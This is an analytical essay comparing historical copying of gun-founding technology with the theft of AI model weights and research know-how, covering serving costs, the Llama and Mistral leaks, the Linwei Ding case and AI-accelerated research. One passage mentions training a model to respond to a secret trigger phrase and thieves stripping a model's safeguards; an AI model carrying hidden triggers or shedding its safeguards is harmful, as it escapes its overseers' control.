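*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since about 1900. An imitator needs enough laboratories, factories and trained people to make use of a foreign design, which the paper calls absorptive capacity. The inventor's know-how must also spread before the weapon is out of date. Both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, so a single defector could explain only a fraction of it.

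As evidence, they compare two rising powers, imperial Germany and China. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for only slightly more than a decade and had neglected some of the new technologies, but it caught up within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its economy grew much faster than imperial Germany's had, and it had far more access to foreign technology, including through cyber espionage. But twenty years later its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22.

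Gilli and Gilli also describe cases in which a design was not enough. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The United States itself failed several times to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, codenamed Fogbank, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had retired or left. It succeeded after ten years and more than $90 million.

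Two cases give limited support to a general claim, and battleships and stealth fighters differ in more than complexity. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the original article. When Gady (2019) asked the two about their critics in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they said the most common objection was that a state with enough political will would find a way. Mauro Gilli answered that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

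*Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (The Diplomat, 2020) raises a different objection: China has access to technology that the Soviet Union struggled to get, because its companies are part of the world's supply chains and its students attend foreign universities. This is a strong point against using Soviet failures to predict Chinese ones. But much of this access is to people, and a student in a foreign laboratory can learn as Collins's physicists did. Tacit knowledge may therefore still matter, but a country may not be able to keep it at home for long.

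More recent evidence is mixed. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* quotes a former senior Pentagon official who says espionage made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The Gillis might agree, since they think stolen designs are much better than none. Erickson (2024) describes a large, tailless new Chinese aircraft whose unprecedented shape means it can't be a simple copy, though the shape is little evidence of how well it performs. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis that China overrates the technology and underrates how American forces combine stealth with everything else. The air force is judging its main rival, but it is probably right that owning a weapon and using it well take different knowledge.

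A cast-iron gun is a single piece of metal, so complexity of this kind cannot explain the trouble at La Cavada or Hagi. Gilli and Gilli think copying was fairly easy around 1900, partly because scientists had begun to explain and write down what practical men already did. The gun cases come from before that time, or from places where the new science was barely known. Copying may have been hard while people understood the materials poorly, become easier as science and machine tools improved, and become harder again as weapons grew more complex. These few cases can't prove this, but it would reconcile the Gillis' view with Harris's.

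### What changed along with the workers

Skilled workers rarely arrived at a foundry without other changes. Gascoigne's men came with new machinery, and La Cavada changed its management and casting method along with its master founder. Saga and Hagi had different amounts of money as well as different instructions. These comparisons therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from skill.

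At Indret, even a well-qualified expert, Wilkinson, could not make up for poor iron and a weak tide mill. This is weaker evidence against Harris than it seems, because if the necessary skill is spread among the workmen, a single manager brings only part of it. Gascoigne brought a whole team to Petrozavodsk, and his works did better. But Petrozavodsk also had its own blast furnaces, which Indret lacked, so this comparison, like the others, doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

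No foundry in the table succeeded without skilled workers of some kind. Saga seems the most obvious exception, but it lacked only foreign founders. Its own craftsmen's skill in related trades apparently made up for some of what the book left out, though they produced many poor castings. Something similar may have happened when Baude joined the Wealden ironfounders at Buxted.

States also probably hired experts for the harder projects, since a founder who could copy a gun by measuring it had no reason to pay for an expert like Wilkinson. That would make experts look less useful than they were. But governments that could afford experts could usually afford good machines and materials too, which makes the experts look more useful than they were. It's hard to know which effect was larger.

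### Copying that left no record

Historians know about hired experts because hiring produced contracts, payrolls and sometimes prosecutions. A founder who studied a rival's drawing, improved his own guns and told nobody would have left no such records. Even for Buxted, nobody knows whether the technique came from Jülich. Troubled projects also tend to leave more records than quietly successful ones, and much of what historians know about La Cavada and Indret comes from inquiries into what went wrong.

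Some failures must also have gone unrecorded, since a founder who tried a stolen plan, failed and went back to his old method had little reason to write about it. The surviving cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often designs alone were enough. There is no well-documented case of a European foundry succeeding with stolen plans alone, but this is only weak evidence that none did.

The surviving testimony is also a problem, because experts such as Wilkinson and Baird rarely played down their own importance, and the workmen whom Harris thought most important left few letters.

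### Necessary, or only quicker

Experienced people cannot have been strictly necessary, because somebody must have made each kind of gun for the first time without a teacher. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly argue that if everyone who knew how to design nuclear weapons died, later scientists could still make them, but would partly have to reinvent them. The practical question is how much time and money the experts saved, and how many failures they prevented.

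The best estimate of what it took to do without skilled workers comes from the domain of Saga, but nobody knows how long Saga would have needed with an experienced founder. Gascoigne's quick results at Petrozavodsk, after years of failure there, suggest that a good team with money and machinery could save years. At La Cavada, where the experts did not know the local iron, they may have saved no time.

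The saving mattered most to a buyer who couldn't afford many failures. Saga could keep paying for them, but Chōshū could not, and an experienced founder might have decided whether it got any guns at all. Delay was also harmful because the technology kept changing, and imported weapons overtook Saga's own.

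## Model weights in the hands of outsiders

A gun founder who obtained a design still had to make the gun, whereas a thief who obtains a weights file has a fully trained model and only has to run it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, the thief would still need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it.

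### What running the file takes

A model's architecture is the layout of its calculation, including how many layers it has and what each layer does with the numbers it receives. Nevo and colleagues thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee agrees that the weights reveal the architecture but thinks they reveal little else about how the developer works. The post is undated and, as Banerjee admits, was written hastily.

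Running a model also requires two smaller items: the right table for splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the right format for requests. With the wrong table or format, a perfect copy of the weights would give bad answers, much as good castings failed when Fuller's borer used the wrong gauges.

Serving software runs the model's calculations and shares the chips among users. Free serving programs exist for open-weight models, and companies that publish weights usually help to make the programs compatible with them. A thief with an unusual closed model would have to adapt a program without that help. A few good engineers could probably do it in days or weeks, although nobody seems to have published a test of this. They would know they had succeeded when the model started to answer sensibly.

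The chips are accelerators, which do many multiplications at once and have fast memory close by. They need electricity and cooling. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They also cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. At the running cost they gave, that sum would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

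### A model of one trillion parameters

The rough calculation below estimates how many chips a thief would need. Its figures for memory, speed and power are round assumptions, and only their general size matters.

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of about a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released in December 2026, is slightly larger, judging by its listing in the model gallery linked from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

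Six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold the 1,000-gigabyte file. Storing the weights at two bytes per parameter would take eleven chips, and storing them at half a byte would take three, with some loss of accuracy. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, but that part changes from one token to the next, so the chips need to hold all the weights.

The model also needs memory to work in. For every conversation in progress, the chips store intermediate results for all the text so far, which saves recalculating them for each new token. Suppose this takes 50 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, then needs 5 gigabytes. A server with eight chips has 1,536 gigabytes, of which the weights take 1,000. If the software takes another 36, the server has room for 100 long conversations at once.

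The chips must also be fast enough. To add one token to each of the 100 conversations, they must read nearly all the weights and all the stored results, about 1.5 terabytes. If each chip can read 8 terabytes a second, the eight together take about 23 thousandths of a second. Each user gets at most about 40 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

The weights take up the same space for one user as for a hundred. Beyond a hundred users, the holder needs a second server with its own copy of the file, and from then on the cost grows in proportion to use. The table assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

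| Long conversations at once | Servers | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 1 | 8 | 12 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 10 | 80 | 120 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 100 | 800 | 1.2 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 120 megawatts |

A server could handle more users if their conversations were short, and fewer if the model were bigger. The investor Tunguz says Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would take 15 of these chips just to hold the model.

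A spy agency that wanted a stolen model for a hundred analysts could therefore run it on a single server. But people increasingly use models as agents, which do long tasks by themselves, and each running agent counts as a conversation. Two hundred people with 50 agents each would need the 800 chips in the table's third row. Selling the model to the public would take a data centre. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could compete with OpenAI in that business, because it has too few chips and could not match OpenAI's economies of scale.

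### The Llama and Mistral leaks

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues knew of one leading model that had leaked irretrievably, and arguably a second. The press reports they cite are about Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral.

In February 2023 Meta offered Llama to approved researchers in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, in early March, someone posted the files where anyone could download them. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest version on a laptop, partly by storing each weight in about half a byte.

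Three days after that, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca. They had trained the smallest Llama further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Llama had mostly continued whatever text it received, but Alpaca followed requests. The Stanford group reported spending less than $600. The training run took 24 chip-hours (three hours on eight chips), compared with the roughly 82,000 that Meta reported for the original model.

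Alpaca is better evidence of what outsiders could do with the weights than of what the leak made possible, because Meta had meant researchers like Stanford's to have them. Gerganov and the Stanford group were also very skilled, but they didn't work for Meta and didn't need anyone from Meta working alongside them.

People with much less skill could then run Llama with Gerganov's program by following a page of instructions. At La Cavada, a loader could pass on his knowledge of how much ore to put in only by teaching someone in person. But much of the knowledge needed to run a model can go into software, which people can copy as easily as the weights.

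In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and called it an old model. The file was compressed, which made it somewhat less accurate than the original. Hobbyists still converted it into a form they could train further, and within weeks were adapting it and merging it with other models.

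Mensch also said that Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, Meta's next release. Some of the press thought the result came close to GPT-4. So a company with good engineers and a large computing cluster had taken another company's published weights and made something considerably better. However, Mistral's founders included former Meta researchers who had worked on the first Llama, so they were already familiar with the method.

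Both leaked models were small by today's standards and could run on one or a few chips, so the leaks are a poor guide to how easily someone could run a stolen model with several trillion parameters.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Today's open-weight models are better evidence, because some of them are that large and are run every day by companies that had no part in making them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes one such company, Fireworks, which was founded in California in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers for its AI systems and tools. Notion, which makes software for organising work, used Fireworks to run open-weight models in its own product, so it didn't need to own the chips or know how to set up the models.

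According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run offline on a phone.

A thief would find stolen weights harder to use than Notion finds open ones. The makers of open-weight models want people to use them, so they publish the architecture and instructions along with the weights. Companies such as Fireworks rent out computers already set up for the popular models. A thief would have to work out more himself, and could not safely give the file to a hosting company that might recognise it. A state with its own data centres could get round this, but a small criminal group would find it seriously difficult.

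### An exact copy of the finished product

A copied weights file is identical to the original and can be copied again without loss. Even with Carron's patterns and plans, Russia had to cast and drill every gun, and some still failed. A failed gun could waste a ton of iron, whereas a thief whose copy of a model fails to run can change the settings and try again within minutes.

The copy will make the same mistakes as the original, just as a gun copied from a drawing with a square breech will have a square breech. It may also contain something the original developer put there on purpose. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase. If a rival later offered the public a suspiciously good model, the developer could type in the phrase to check whether the model was its own.

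A stolen weights file is therefore much more useful than a stolen gun design to someone who wants to use the technology at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), says that it gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". A thief can also train the model further for his own purposes, as the Stanford group did.

The file is much less useful for making a successor, because it leaves out the training data and most of the method. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone may download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code so that others can repeat the work. Most well-known open models come with only the weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. The companies that made them may have withheld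 the rest to protect their advantage, though they may also have worried about lawsuits over the data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it, and Banerjee suggests that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat trade secrets when asked. Mistral's work on Llama 2 shows that a skilled team can improve on someone else's weights without the original data. But to train a new model from scratch, the thief would need to get the know-how elsewhere.

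### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is consistent with the earlier cases if leaks by people who already had access don't count as thefts. No confirmed theft of weights from a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, seems to have become public since.

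In a smaller case, criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that they reached the unfinished model weights of a few customers, as well as billing records and pieces of datasets. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data. There is no sign that these were frontier models.

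The weights probably weren't the main target either. Fireworks linked the break-ins to a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig quotes Google's investigators, who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. These criminals wanted access to models already running on someone else's chips. Open-weight files are free, so a group without a data centre may gain more by stealing computing power.

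The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights. A state that stole them would have good reason to run the model quietly, and Banerjee expects it to avoid the diplomatic damage of being found out. The developer might not notice the theft, since it would still have its own copy, or might prefer not to announce it. The records of the gun trade also leave out thefts that went unnoticed or were kept quiet.

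### Value as time gained

Stealing a model gives the thief an advantage only until they could get an equally good one without stealing. Since open-weight models are free, one way to estimate the value of a theft is by how long they take to match the stolen model.

Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index of general ability that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

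The 93-day lag includes the time since Kimi came out, so it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. A thief who had taken Fable 5.1 on the day it came out would have had a better model than any open-weight one for those 64 days, less the time needed to get it running.

For a released model, the time gained is the lag, minus the model's age when the thief takes it, minus his set-up time. For an unreleased model, it is the lag plus the time left until release, minus the set-up time. The table assumes two weeks for set-up and uses two lags. The first is Kimi's 64 days. The second is six and a half months, which is about how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

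| When the thief takes the weights | Time gained with a 64-day lag | Time gained with a lag of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months before release | 230 days | 361 days |
| 3 months before release | 140 days | 271 days |
| On release day | 50 days | 181 days |
| 6 weeks after release | 8 days | 139 days |

A thief who takes a model six months before release therefore gains more than four times as much as one who takes it on release day if the lag is short, and twice as much if the lag is long. The real advantage would usually be a bit smaller, because developers keep improving a model until release, so an early copy would be weaker.

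Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer than 64 days. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can't easily train a model to do well on questions they haven't seen. If so, open-weight models are further behind than their published scores suggest, and a theft would save the thief more time.

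The lag also doesn't measure what a particular thief could do without stealing. China's developers make most of the best open-weight models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A Chinese agency with access to those private models would gain less from theft than the table shows. The lag might also be longer if developers could not learn from each other's products. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese firms of using closed models' outputs to copy them.

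Anyone who can buy access to a released model has little reason to steal it just to use it. A thief would mainly gain privacy and freedom from the developer's rules. An intelligence service would not want to send its secrets to a foreign company, and a criminal would not want the developer to see his requests or close his account.

Theft also saves money for a thief who would otherwise have trained a comparable model. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the saving shrinks quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that still holds, a rival who waits a year needs a little more than a third as much computing.

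Gun technology became outdated far more slowly than AI models do. The Petrozavodsk works was still using Gascoigne's boring machines almost sixty years after he installed them. A weights file never wears out, but the advantage it gives may last only months.

### The argument over what those months are worth

Nevo and colleagues called the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels" because they hold the results of its spending on computing, data and research in a single file. They acknowledged a "lively debate" over how strongly different models needed securing, "if at all", and thought the answer depended partly on whether people could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

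Stealing a released model became less worthwhile as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, caught up with closed ones. SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, compared models on four tests, setting the best score to 100. Llama 2, an open-weight model from July 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models closed that gap only in July 2024. By the end of that year, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

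Banerjee uses this to argue that stolen weights may not sell for much. He imagines a state paying $100 million or more for them, but doubts they would be worth that much if free models were only a couple of months behind. He is more worried that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or to develop weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that stolen models might have none of the protections a legitimate developer would apply.

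This worry is reasonable, but people can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the theft adds only the capabilities that open models don't yet have. That difference might be very small in ordinary office work but could be large in cybersecurity, where open models lag further behind and an attacker benefits most from a flaw before anyone has repaired it. An attacker who had a better model than most defenders for six months could do serious damage, even if everyone had an equally good one by the end.

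The case for guarding weights is strongest for models that only the company can use. The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, argues that attention has gone to public products such as ChatGPT while the real danger is the theft of internal models. It calls for the US government to help companies protect them. Banerjee largely agrees, but for a different reason. He thinks that stealing an internal model that made AI research five times faster could let a country that was behind jump ahead. If an unreleased model doesn't speed up research like this, he thinks it may not be worth much more than a released one.

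His example implies that a thief could do fifteen months' research in three. That is probably an overestimate, because much AI research consists of experiments that need a great many chips, and a thief short of chips could not run five times as many experiments. The owner would also have the same model, more chips to run it on and people who already knew how to use it. The theft might therefore do more to keep the thief from falling further behind than to put him ahead.

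## Stolen know-how, hired researchers and models that do skilled work

To build a better model than the one he stole, a thief needs at least some of the method that is not in the weights file. He could steal documents that describe it, or hire people who know it, as France and Russia did with gunfounding. He could also put the stolen model to work on the problem, which nobody could do with a stolen gun.

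### The files Linwei Ding took

The best-documented case of stolen AI know-how is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train one large model. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The Wire China's long account of the trial puts the full upload at more than 14,000 pages, of which 2,425 contained the alleged secrets.

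The secrets described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. The Justice Department mentions no model weights. Ding therefore had part of the method for training and running large models but no trained model, which is almost the reverse of what a weights thief has. His files resembled Carron's plans for a boring mill more than a finished gun.

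Ding had been looking for a job in China since 2020. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer, and by early 2023 he and its chairman were planning to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training a language model. He left Rongshu that April and founded his own company, Zhisuan, in October. He told investors that he would copy Google's system and adapt it to Chinese conditions. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing power.

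Ding mostly advertised his own expertise. One of his slides claimed that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computer on this scale. He could hardly have advertised the documents, but the investors seem to have cared about what he could explain. In April 2023, when he already had most of the files, a venture capital firm turned down his and Rongshu's project because "many technical points still weren't covered".

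Nobody is known to have built anything with the files. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time, and prosecutors alleged that the product in its demonstration video was really Google's. They offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone or opened his notes after uploading them. An expert witness hired by the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to replicate even part of Google's system. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

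This doesn't prove that the files were useless. The FBI searched Ding's house in January 2024, about three months after he set up the company and a day before he was due to fly back to Beijing. Saga needed nine months to cast its first gun, even with a lord who paid for everything. With a few years, a large team and enough chips, Ding might have built something, though his own experience would have helped him as much as the files.

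In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, the investment firm that had taken a 7 per cent stake in it; and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

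Other recent cases give even less evidence of what stolen know-how is worth. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' secrets. In 2026 an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and received a sentence of time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Courts can decide whether information was secret, valuable and unlawfully taken without finding out whether the recipient could have made it work, so even a conviction is poor evidence on that point.

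Rivals can also copy a model from its outputs, without taking weights or documents. In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese firms of doing this and called it the "critical core" of the firms' development work, which China denies (CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026)).

### Hiring the people instead

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about an internal Google library. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When asked about confidentiality, he said that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once an employee has left. American law works roughly this way, although it still protects a specific secret that someone carries in his head. Eighteenth-century Britain tried to stop skilled artisans from working abroad, whereas the United States mostly leaves engineers free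 to go and protects the information instead.

California, where many leading AI companies are based, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. In Britain, by contrast, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff from joining a rival for up to a year, while still paying them. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States.

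Companies pay a great deal for the best people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a competitor, and Meta's technology chief replied that offers of that size were for a few senior posts. Even so, William Wilkinson's tenfold pay rise looks modest by comparison. Rongshu had offered Ding much less, 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, which was not an exceptional salary for an experienced engineer in Silicon Valley.

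Pay isn't a reliable measure of how much a project depends on someone's skill. High pay suggests that AI companies value experienced people, but it doesn't show that a rival couldn't manage without them. A researcher may decide how to use chips worth billions of dollars, so even slightly better judgement could repay an enormous salary. Companies may also be paying partly to keep that person from joining a competitor. At La Cavada, by contrast, the loaders earned little more than labourers, although the foundry would have had trouble replacing them.

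There is better evidence that people carry methods with them. Former OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on its GPT-3 model, founded Anthropic in 2021 and released their own chatbot, Claude, two years later. Mistral's founders included former Meta researchers. But both companies also raised a lot of money, bought or rented many chips and hired other good engineers, and researchers had already published much of the basic method. As with Gascoigne's voyage to Petrozavodsk, the founders' experience came along with too many other things to tell how much it contributed.

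Experience from one company doesn't always suit another. Before Rongshu, a recruiter had put Ding in touch with several Chinese firms, but most of these contacts came to nothing. One firm worried that Google's engineers "may not be well adapted" elsewhere, because Google had built most of its systems itself and integrated them so closely. Richters had the same problem at La Cavada. A company that wanted Google's method might need to hire a group of its engineers and perhaps copy some of the surrounding systems.

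### A model that supplies skilled labour

A capable model can write software, plan experiments and analyse the results, which is much of what an AI company's research staff do. The foundries may therefore be a misleading precedent, because a thief who steals such a model also gets some of the skilled labour he lacked. He can run many copies of it and doesn't have to bargain over wages, as he would with hired researchers.

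AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The best public evidence of how this affects their research comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

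The pace was anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on which benchmarks METR used and how it analysed them. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

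In response, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

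If they are right, a thief could soon steal an AI model that can do the work of the world's best researchers. But METR's report was the biggest reason for the new forecast, so the forecast adds little independent support to the report. The forecasters' previous model, published less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November, even on its most aggressive settings. Progress might have been faster than expected, or METR's estimate might be too high.

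METR also studied the model in ideal conditions. The Anthropic staff using it had built it, knew its weaknesses, and had the company's data, code and chips. The results therefore show how much AI can add to an experienced team, but don't directly show what it could do for one that has never trained a leading model.

This matters less for some thieves than for others. Chinese companies train models only a few months behind the best American ones, so they have plenty of experienced people, and a stolen model would help them much as it helps Anthropic. A government with no such companies would need the model to replace the staff it lacks, which is closer to how Saga relied on Huguenin's book.

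### How much the chips limit the thief

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Some of Anthropic's acceleration would then come from these chips. Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below 50 per cent, compared with METR's figure of 80 per cent.

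He illustrates the argument with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, in which the pace of progress in AI software is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. With the same chips, AI would have to make researchers about 2.6 times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

The table applies the formula to a thief who has as many researchers as a leading company but not always as many chips. A pace of 1.0 is the leading company's pace before it had any help from AI.

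| Research labour, with the model's help | As many chips for experiments | Half as many | A tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2.6 times | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

A thief with a tenth of the chips would therefore make slower progress with help from today's models than the leading company made without any. To do much better, he would need a model that made his researchers about ten times as productive. The company he stole it from would then be progressing almost three times as fast as he was.

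The table overstates how well the thief would do, because it leaves out the chips needed to run the model. If the model did all the research itself, labour would also depend on chips. Since the two powers add up to one, a thief with a tenth of the owner's chips would then progress at a tenth of the owner's pace. The thief's progress depends more on how many chips he has as the stolen model replaces more of the people.

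Nobody has measured the exponents in the formula precisely, and a thief with few chips might choose his experiments more carefully. But he would have to choose very well to make up for a tenfold difference. This limit also explains why stealing a model that does skilled work isn't the same as stealing a research department. The model needs an enormous number of chips to do research, much as a very good gun founder might need an enormous amount of fuel.

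### Unpublished methods

A model learns mostly from what people have written, so it may lack information about how its own developer trained it. In that case, it might help a thief as a well-read engineer would, by explaining the published methods and suggesting what to try. Sugitani had nobody to ask when the iron would not flow out of the furnace at Saga, and even such advice could have saved him several castings. But he would still have had to find out how Iwami iron behaved in his own furnace.

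Anthropic clearly thinks it has methods worth hiding. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have commercial reasons to redact too much, so this doesn't prove that the information is very valuable. But it suggests that a good part of the missing method isn't tacit knowledge, since the redacted material had already been written down.

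If so, a thief could steal much of it as documents. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights as well. The two would be more useful together, because the thief could ask the model to read the recipe, write any missing software and work out why the first attempts had failed.

He would still be short of training data. He might make up some of the shortfall with text from the stolen model, much as the Stanford group used another model's answers to train Alpaca. But a model trained mainly on another model's output may have many of the same weaknesses, and it won't necessarily be better than the original.

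### Directing and checking the work

METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers, such as writing software that either passes its tests or doesn't. An inexperienced team could use a stolen model quite safely for such tasks, because the tests would catch many of the model's mistakes. Lorica thinks it is unclear how well METR's results apply to more complex work.

Research also involves judgments that nobody can check so quickly, such as which of twenty promising ideas should get the next month's chips, and whether a small improvement in a small model will carry over to a large one. People who have trained several models have seen ideas like these fail before. A team that hasn't may not notice when the stolen model gives bad advice, especially if the advice sounds confident. They would know from a failed training run that something was wrong, but perhaps not what, as with a gun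 that burst during proof firing.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the models' judgement improves. Lifland and colleagues base their forecast partly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, which they expect to keep improving quickly. If a model chose experiments better than the thief's staff, he would gain by letting it decide. But he would also be trusting a model that somebody else had trained, and fewer people would be able to tell whether it was doing what he wanted.

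### Evidence that a model can replace the missing staff

The most direct test would be an experiment with four teams of good programmers, all given the same chips and the same time to train a new model to a set standard. Two teams would include people who had trained leading models, and two would not. One team of each kind would have help from a capable AI model. If the inexperienced team with AI did about as well as the experienced team with AI, the AI would have replaced the missing experience. If the inexperienced team with AI did better than the one without it but stayed well behind the experts, the AI would have helped with the experts' work without replacing them.

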